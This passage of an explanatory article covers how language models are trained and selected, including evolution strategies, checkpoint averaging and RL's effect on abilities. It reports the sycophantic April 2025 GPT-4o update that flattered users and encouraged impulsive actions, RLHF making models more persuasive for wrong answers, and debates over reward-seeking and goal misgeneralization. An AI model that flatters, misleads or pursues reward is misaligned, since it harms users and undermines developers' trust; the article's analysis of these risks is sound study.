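*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies with reward models trained on people's choices to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. The method adjusts only a few thousand numbers in a small add-on to the model. On prompts about safety and helpfulness, GPT-4o rated the evolution strategy's answers better 12% of the time, GRPO's better equally often, and the rest as ties.

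Answers from the Llama model became 19% longer with the evolution strategy and 15% longer with GRPO, so the evolution strategy did not protect against a possible bias towards length.

These were research experiments, and the team released no models. No developer is publicly known to have trained a released chatbot on human preferences with an evolution strategy, though the leading companies rarely say which algorithms they use. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies vs Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which promotes evolution strategies, says that techniques like PPO and GRPO have shaped nearly every production language model.

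The main attraction is simpler computation. Without backpropagation, training needs little more memory than running the model. Separate machines can test different copies and exchange only eight bytes for each, a random seed and a score, instead of billions of slopes. Korotyshova and colleagues could fit a compressed model with 72 billion weights on a single chip. With 128 chips, they trained a 32-billion-weight model to a set accuracy in maths 7.8 times as fast as with GRPO, although they hadn't adjusted GRPO's batch size for so many chips.

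Evolution strategies require scoring a large number of answers. In one experiment on following instructions, the evolution strategy needed about 1.76 million scored answers, while GRPO needed about 123,000. Scoring so many answers with a large reward model could use up the time that the evolution strategy saves elsewhere.

Graded scores from a reward model may reduce the number of copies needed. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, copies often get equal scores, which don't show how to change the model. Cho and Han attribute much of the need for about 30 copies to right-or-wrong rewards in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*.

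An evolution strategy can also reward qualities of a model as a whole, because each score applies to a complete set of weights. For instance, developers could reward a copy for how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy over hundreds of questions, which can't be measured from a single answer. Qiu and colleagues list such rewards among their next steps.

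## Do developers ever choose among several trained models?

Developers often train several versions of a chatbot and release only one, so this part of the culling picture is true. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says companies very commonly end up with several final candidates. These candidates usually perform about equally well overall but do best at different tasks, because they were trained with different methods or settings.

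Unlike Grey's students, every candidate has already learned by gradient descent. The candidates differ mainly because of the developers' decisions about data, rewards and settings, not random changes to the weights. They can also share a base model, so training extra ones takes much less compute. With the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 once, OpenAI could have repeated the PPO stage of its largest InstructGPT about 60 times.

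### How developers pick a candidate

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical process. To fine-tune a reasoning model, the team repeated the same training with several learning rates (the step size in gradient descent). They picked the best candidates using standard tests, then asked each one informal "vibe-test" questions before making a final choice.

A single training run also gives developers several models to choose from, because they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the checkpoints within each of 75 runs. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Some of that difference is luck, so the checkpoint with the highest score isn't necessarily better than the last one, which developers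 could use without testing any of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of choosing a candidate is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which is also a well-known failure. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI updated it regularly. For the April update, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it more recent data.

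New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI narrowed these to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

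OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. OpenAI says its other tests looked good, so it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective impressions alone. It released HH, and later called that decision wrong.

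The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began replacing HH with the previous version, GG, which took about a day.

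### Was it the reward or the choice?

The reward changed the model's weights, while the A/B test only gave OpenAI a reason to release HH instead of another finalist or the existing version. OpenAI said that the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch a fault that came from the ratings, because it measured much the same thing. People who give a thumbs-up to flattery will probably also prefer a flattering model in a short trial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The experienced staff who ran the vibe check did notice the problem, probably because they were judging something other than whether they enjoyed the answers.

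The public accounts don't show how much of the flattery came from each step. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say how flattering the other finalists were, or whether all of them had been trained with the new reward. Choosing HH mattered a great deal if another finalist was much less flattering, but hardly at all if they were all about the same. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it may not have comparable scores for the finalists.

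The cause within training is also uncertain. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But some of the sycophancy was older than HH. Although OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic.

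OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Companies can also test candidate models outside their own products. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. Unlike a reward model's scores, which apply to single answers, these apply to whole models.

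Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. A company could see the scores of all its versions and publish only one.

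The researchers, many of whom worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, then tested how much this might help. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single version would on average. They also entered an 8-billion-weight model called Aya Vision on the real leaderboard twice, under different names, without telling the site. The two identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097.

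### Why the winner's score is too high

As with RandOpt's top copy, the winner's score is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. If a company tests 27 equally good versions with a true score of 1,200, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will typically be about 1,220.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will typically score about 28 points above average. Luck and quality contribute equally to the differences in score, so the company gets a model that is only about 14 points better than average, and the published score overstates the improvement.

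LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, accepted that this effect exists but said it was small. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes LMArena's own simulation, in which the best of 50 identical models gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. LMArena was replying to an earlier version of the researchers' simulation, which had shown a gain of about 100 points, and objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

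The estimates are easier to compare as win rates. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

| Comparison | Difference in score | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same Aya model | 17 | 52% |
| Two versions of the larger Aya model | 38 | 55% |
| Best of 20 versions (Singh and colleagues' simulation) | About 50 | 57% |
| Best of 50 identical models (LMArena's simulation) | About 11 | 52% |

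LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. The margins for the two different versions overlapped slightly too. But a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from chance variation, even when no single difference is statistically convincing.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a bias. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators distinguish real differences between versions from luck in the voting. They argue that helping companies find their best version is part of a leaderboard's job, and that luck fades as new users vote. This answers the statistical problem well, provided the new votes come after the company has chosen. The programmer Willison was disappointed with LMArena's first response for another reason. He thought that if companies can test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw all but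 the winner, they have a strong incentive to build models that do well on the leaderboard.

New votes also can't correct for voters' tastes, so a model that wins by flattering people or writing longer answers will keep winning however many people vote. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to people, and released a different version to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it would add the public version to the leaderboard and that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

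Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows every developer to test several versions privately. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### Combining instead of discarding

When developers choose one candidate model, they lose whatever the others did better. OpenAI reduces this loss by testing many small adjustments to its training process separately, then combining them in one updated model. Adjustments that work well alone can still have bad effects together, as the GPT-4o update showed.

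Other developers combine the trained models themselves by averaging their weights:

θ_merged = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the separate models, and λ₁ and λ₂ are their shares, which usually add up to 1. Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 1). Training one copy on maths changes them to (3, 1), and training another on programming changes them to (1, 2). An equal average is (2, 1.5), which contains half of each change. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a version in which the shares don't have to add up to 1. Developers can then add both changes in full, which gives (3, 2).

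Averaging their weights works because the copies started from the same model and are still fairly similar. Two networks trained from different random starts can store the same information in different weights, so their average may be useless.

The simplest use is to average several checkpoints from one run. In the example of predicting "lamb", the best value of w was about 1.1. Each new text pushes w a little too far up or down, so an average of its recent values is likely to be closer to 1.1 than the latest value is. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints from pretraining, counting the newer ones more heavily, and reports that the result was consistently better than any individual checkpoint. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia's base model was also an average of recent checkpoints. But averaging doesn't always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source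 Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of the several averages tried was better overall than the checkpoint already chosen, so the developers kept that checkpoint.

Olmo 3 offers a rare comparison of training, choosing and averaging. Its developers twice trained the same 32-billion-weight base model on a mix of data that included a lot of maths and code, changing only the random seed. These were its scores on a group of maths tests:

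| Model | Maths score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.4 |
| After the first run | 66.8 |
| After the second run | 65.4 |
| Average of the two runs | 69.7 |

Gradient descent added at least 17 points in each run. The better run was only 1.4 points ahead of the other, and averaging them added another 2.9. In early tests with a 7-billion-weight model, averaging gave no similar benefit, so the team used a single run for that model.

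### Merging specialists

Some developers train a separate specialist for each skill and then combine them. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes two ways to do this without averaging weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.2 on answers written by its specialists, while the makers of MiMo Flash V2 used several specialists as teachers for on-policy distillation.

*Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes how Cohere averaged the weights of its specialist models. The company started with one model that could already follow instructions and trained six specialists from it, in programming, safety, answering from documents, maths, languages, and long texts. It averaged them, used the result as the starting point for six new specialists trained on preferences or checkable rewards, and averaged those too. Averaging didn't guarantee that people would like the combined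 model's answers, so Cohere finished by alternating between training on fixed preference pairs and RLHF.

The finished model kept most, but not all, of the specialists' skills. It did better than the programming specialist on SWE-bench Verified, solving 26.8% of the problems compared with 23.4%, but worse at translating COBOL programs into Python, scoring 55.7% compared with 64.6%. Some of these differences may come from the final stage of training.

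Cohere had to find the specialists' shares by trial and error. Giving one specialist a larger share usually improved its own skill, but the effect on other skills was hard to predict. The team took the best combination so far, changed the shares slightly, tested the new models and kept the changes that helped. Making each new model took little computing, but testing was slow because Cohere used 500 measures.

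This search for the right shares is close to what Grey's builder bot does, since both make altered versions of a good model and keep the best. But Cohere adjusted only six numbers at a time, after gradient descent had already set the model's 111 billion weights.

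## Does RLHF create new behaviour or bring out what the model already had?

Selection can also take place inside a single model. A base model gives some probability to many kinds of answer, including good ones, and training may mainly make the good ones more likely. On this view, reinforcement learning brings out abilities that the model gained in pretraining. Another view is that reinforcement learning can also create behaviour the base model didn't have. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where a computer checks the answers, and it may not apply to training on people's preferences.

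### Can a probability of zero ever rise?

The best policy under a KL penalty only multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by some factor, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Read literally, this means RLHF could never produce an answer the reference model couldn't.

But language models don't normally give any answer a probability of exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token some chance, so every possible text has some chance too. The factor can also be enormous. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 1.4 points above the others becomes about 1.2 million times as likely relative to them, which is enough to raise its probability from one in a million to a little over 50%.

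Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the model writes. Sampling 64 answers to each of DeepSeek's 144,000 maths questions would give about 9 million answers. A solution that the model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing on each attempt would almost certainly not be among them.

Long training can make such solutions more common. Suppose a solution needs three steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, so it finds the whole solution once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 50%, the model will succeed once in eight attempts. Developers can also replace the reference model with the current policy partway through training. If the policy reached the optimum each time, m rounds with the same reward would change the factor from exp(r/β) to exp(mr/β), so the result would depend less and less on the original model.

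### Giving both models hundreds of attempts

To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. This is like best-of-n sampling with a perfect judge. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

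A model can improve on a single attempt and get worse on many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with one attempt at problems in maths, programming and questions about images, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion weights than for its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy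 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's working for 25 very hard school maths problems that it had answered correctly at least once, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. With distillation, by contrast, a model trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. Training on another model's text can therefore give a model methods it would rarely or never find by itself.

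If a model produces a solution once in 256 attempts, a user who asks once will almost certainly not see it. For that user, making the solution reliable is as useful as giving the model a new ability. The distinction still matters for explaining whether the model learned the solution during RLHF or could already produce it.

### Does longer training change the result?

The models that Yue and colleagues tested may not have trained for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, and its title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, later tested this claim by giving the starting model and the second version of the ProRL model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions,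 the starting model alone solved another 175, and the trained model alone solved another 48.

Chance accounts for some of these differences, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But the losses outnumbered the gains in every model Wu, Xuan and colleagues examined. The most impressive improvements were often in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 12% to 96%, although the starting model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model still outperformed its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested, so long training may have added some new ability there.

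### When training seems to add a skill

Outsiders can't easily tell what is new to a commercial base model, because they don't know everything in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

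Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems in that range, because the models could already solve them. But training the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were far too hard didn't work as well.

The models still needed some relevant pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues moved the problems to a different setting, such as from a zoo to a school, reinforcement learning helped only if basic examples from the new setting made up at least about 1% of the pretraining data. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities when the tasks are slightly beyond what it can do reliably.

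Other experiments found that models can learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of maths problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. This raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three problems to 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper averages accuracy over eight attempts, so the result doesn't show what the starting model could have done with hundreds. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and found that trained models could arrange calculations in ways that hadn't appeared in training. They argue that pass@k alone doesn't reveal this kind of learning.

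Entirely new methods are harder to find. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to do arithmetic with made-up symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model can solve either kind by working forwards or backwards, but working forwards suits the first kind and backwards the second.

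Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model, one on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture of the two. All three started at about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, but the mixed version reached at least 95%. It had learned which method to use for which problem. It also got better at carrying out the methods, but they saw no new methods. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar limit in maths, where accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

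Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as new. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine familiar steps in longer or different ways, including some that it could not produce in practice before. There is much less evidence that it teaches the model new basic steps.

### Why would random rewards help?

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a bad reward might be enough to improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a Qwen maths model with 7 billion weights, but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random and wrong-answer rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

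Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. But if every answer had used code with the same success rate as before, accuracy would have risen only to 60.9%. More frequent use of code can therefore account for at most about half of the improvement, unless the answers with code also got better.

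Random rewards push each answer's probability up and down equally often, so the basic policy gradient should have no overall direction. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which stops training from pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved past a set limit. With a limit of 20%, clipping can block downward pushes on a token that has a probability of 0.9, but it never blocks upward ones, because a 20% rise would take the probability above 1. This slightly biases the model towards what it already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account, in which clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

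Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. A Llama model did so 3.8% of the time, and neither model could do it for a newer test. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The researchers also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat format. Gan and Isola similarly traced part of RandOpt's gains to formatting.

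Memorised answers can't fully explain the improvements, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw them on synthetic problems too. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, the later version gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The later version's luckiest run went from 13.5% to 80%. Picking the best of many runs with random rewards is more like Grey's warehouse than ordinary reinforcement learning is.

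*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and treats the question as open. It notes that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. So random rewards can bring out a useful habit in some models, but they can't replace correct rewards.

### What about training on human preferences?

None of those maths results directly concerns RLHF. No program can check whether any of 256 replies to a request for advice is good enough, so pass@k has no simple equivalent for human preferences.

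Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model with the chatbot Meta had made from it using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. For each token in the chatbot's answers to 1,000 prompts, they checked how the base model ranked that token given the text before it. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words that set the style or signalled caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the differences were larger near the start of an answer.

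This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they would to a user. At each word, the base model was given the chatbot's answer so far, which had already steered it in the right direction. An answer that starts with "Sorry" can be completely different from one that starts with "Here", even if the first word is the only one the base model didn't predict.

The researchers also tried to get assistant-like answers from base models without changing any weights. They put a general description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges before each question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety:

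| Llama 2 model | Question in a simple template | With three examples | Meta's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A good prompt therefore brought out most of the behaviour that these ratings measured. The examples had an advantage, though, because Lin and colleagues wrote them in the style of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. Prompting had helped GPT-3 less, and it still lost to InstructGPT. The difference may be due to better base models, better examples or the use of AI judges.

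The results suggest that much of a chatbot's knowledge and some of its manner come from the base model, but they don't rule out that RLHF sometimes creates new behaviour. For example, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model better at persuading people of wrong answers, but they didn't test whether the starting model could argue as persuasively if given many attempts.

### What happens to behaviour that training suppresses?

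The formula for the best policy makes bad answers rare but doesn't remove them. Suppose the reference model gives harmful advice in 20% of its answers to a certain kind of prompt, and the reward model scores those answers 4 points lower than the rest. With β at 0.5, the best policy still gives harmful advice about 84 times in a million.

Real training may not get that far. In the three-answer example, each answer's logit changed by its probability times its advantage. If two answers have the same advantage, but one appears in 20% of attempts and the other once in 10,000, the rarer answer's logit changes 2,000 times less. Once a behaviour is rare, it seldom appears in training, so training does little to make it rarer.

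The ProRL comparison also measured how much of a suppressed behaviour can remain after training, although it looked at correct maths solutions that training had suppressed by accident. For AIME problems that only the starting model could solve, Wu, Xuan and colleagues took correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and measured how likely each model was to produce them. The typical probability per token was about 0.81 in the starting model and 0.72 in the trained one. Over 100 tokens, that drop makes a solution about 90,000 times less likely. A model can therefore almost stop producing a piece of text while still predicting each token of it fairly well. This doesn't prove that the trained model could still find the solutions by itself, and deliberate safety training may work differently.

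Lin and colleagues' comparison of chatbots supports the same conclusion. Words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry", were among those that training changed most, while words that carried information mostly stayed the same. This suggests that training changed how the models responded more than the information they had stored. But the researchers examined only the answers the chatbots gave, not what the chatbots could have written instead of refusing.

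Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in testing. If a model gives harmful advice 84 times in a million, a developer who tries 1,000 suitable prompts has a 92% chance of seeing no harmful advice.

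## Does it matter for safety whether training is seen as selection?

Two models can give the same answer to every training prompt and still behave differently in other situations, because they have learned different rules. Since 2022, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have argued about which rules training tends to produce. They often call training "selection". By this they sometimes mean culling, as in Grey's warehouse, but more often they mean only that training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, which is true of RLHF. They also use words such as "want" and "goal", which describe behaviour here. A model has a goal if it acts to bring about the same result in many different situations.

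### A hundred dogs

One argument that RLHF will make models deceptive is that people reward answers they approve of, people can be fooled, and models want reward, so models will learn to fool people. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), Sam Ringer disputes the premise that models want reward.

A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting learns that sitting brings biscuits. In reinforcement learning, the training software uses the scores of a language model's answers only to change its weights, so the model itself receives nothing. Ringer therefore compares the process to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, until eventually the dogs sit on command without any of them ever having had a biscuit.

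A commenter replied that Ringer's breeding analogy describes a genetic algorithm. Gradient descent depends on calculating how each weight affects the behaviour, whereas a breeder can select dogs that sit without knowing why they do. In the commenter's version, a trainer watches a single dog's brain as it responds, alters the brain to make sitting more likely, erases the dog's memories and asks it to sit again. This is closer to a policy-gradient step, and it keeps Ringer's main point because the dog still never receives a reward.

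Ringer's conclusions don't depend on killing any dogs. He splits the argument about deception into two:

- People approve of some answers that they would reject if they knew more, and training makes such answers more common. The model doesn't need to want anything. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, fits this description.
- Training produces a model with a goal, and deceiving people helps the model to achieve it. This needs a separate argument that training will produce such a goal.

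Both versions require only that training favours high-scoring behaviour. The original argument fails because it wrongly assumes that wanting reward is part of how reinforcement learning works.

### Can a model learn to pursue reward?

Ringer was restating part of "Reward is not the optimization target", an essay that the alignment researcher Alex Turner had published earlier in 2022. Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward strengthens or weakens the computations that led to the model's action. He concluded that reward shapes a model's habits of thought and doesn't automatically become its goal.

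In one of his examples, a robot puts rubbish in a bin and a person presses a button to reward it. Training strengthens routines such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has never reinforced a routine for doing so. Pressing it would also gradually train the robot to press the button instead of collecting rubbish, and a robot that aims to collect rubbish would avoid that.

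Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If the robot gets reward only when rubbish lands in the bin, training equally favours a robot that pursues tidiness and one that pursues reward.

Not everyone accepts this. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems, for example, choose each move by searching for the highest predicted reward, and Turner's argument was not mainly about those. Other critics think the dispute is partly about words. The training algorithm changes the weights to raise the reward, but that does not show whether the trained model pursues reward.

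The most serious objection is that a language model has already read about reinforcement learning during pretraining, so training can reinforce its thoughts about reward. A robot that learns from scratch has no concept of reward early on, so it has no such thoughts to reinforce. But if a chatbot writes "the grader probably checks the format" while working on a problem and then scores well, the update makes that sentence more likely too. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't make reward a model's main goal.

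Turner's argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it doesn't rule out that some models become reward-seekers. Neither side's case depends on training working by discarding some models and keeping others.

### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun shows how one reward can fit two rules. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train a small network to play it. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

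The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained player still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the network had mostly learned to go right. The coin still had some effect, since the player collected more coins than one that couldn't see them.

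Ringer first explained this result by saying that the model wanted the coin in training and something else in the test. He found the result much less confusing once he saw that the reward had favoured both rules all along.

Making 1,000 players and keeping the best would not have solved the problem, because players that followed either rule could have got perfect scores. To separate them, a developer needs training levels where the two rules lead to different places. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the player's behaviour, even though a player that always ran right and missed half of those coins would lose only 1% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the trained player then found coins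 anywhere.

More varied training levels help only if the intended rule and the unintended one lead to different behaviour in some of them. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the player learned to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze. When the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The varied positions had stopped it from relying on location, but the target in training was always both yellow and a line, so the player couldn't learn whether colour or shape mattered.

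### Did evolution get what it selected for?

The best-known version of the selection argument, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws on human evolution. They argue that developers can't reliably control what an advanced AI will want. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people mostly want things like food, sex and love. Those desires used to lead to children, but many people now use contraception. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", applies this to AI. Its questions include why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things, according to *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website.

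Although evolution culled organisms, the argument doesn't depend on culling, because a single network trained with gradients on CoinRun also learned a substitute for the real goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this failure to evolution, and explain that substitutes are often simpler to learn and bring more frequent rewards. For example, people eat several times a day but have children much less often.

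The two processes are also related mathematically. Suppose the members of a population have a trait with average value w, small random differences with variance σ², and an average of f(w) offspring. If offspring inherit the trait, the average in the next generation shifts by about

σ² · f′(w) / f(w),

where f′(w) is the slope of f. The shift therefore follows the slope, as in gradient ascent. *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes this point and describes backpropagation as a vastly more efficient way to calculate the update. An argument about the direction in which selection pushes can therefore apply to both, while an argument based on evolution's slowness or waste doesn't carry over.

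### Are dogs a better comparison?

Critics on LessWrong reply that AI training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. Nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved, or checked whether they were developing the intended desires. Dog breeders choose which dogs reproduce and what the dogs have to do, and after thousands of years most dogs are friendly to people. Developers likewise choose the prompts and the reward. If they notice that a model has learned the wrong rule, they can add examples where that rule fails, as in CoinRun.

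The critics add that gradient descent gives developers two advantages over breeders. It calculates a change for every weight instead of waiting for a useful mutation. It also starts from a model that already has concepts such as honesty and human welfare, while a genome contains no concept of leaving more descendants. Training may only have to connect an existing concept to the model's behaviour, which should be easier than creating both the concept and the connection.

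Yudkowsky and Soares answer the last point well in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page on the book's website. They argue that understanding something is different from being like it. A model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and it can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. So a model's ability to explain what its developers want doesn't show that it will do what they want.

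Breeding also produces traits that nobody selected for, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares gives the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection controlled only how tigers looked to deer. On this view, training controls only the qualities that developers test, and an AI differs from known animals in far more ways than a new breed of dog does.

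Both sides agree that many rules would fit the training data. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these rules aren't equally likely, because neural networks tend to learn simple ones. They also cite evidence that networks from separate training runs often end up similar, so the result may be more predictable than the comparison with evolution suggests. But a simple rule can still be the wrong one. For example, "go right" is at least as simple as "go to the coin".

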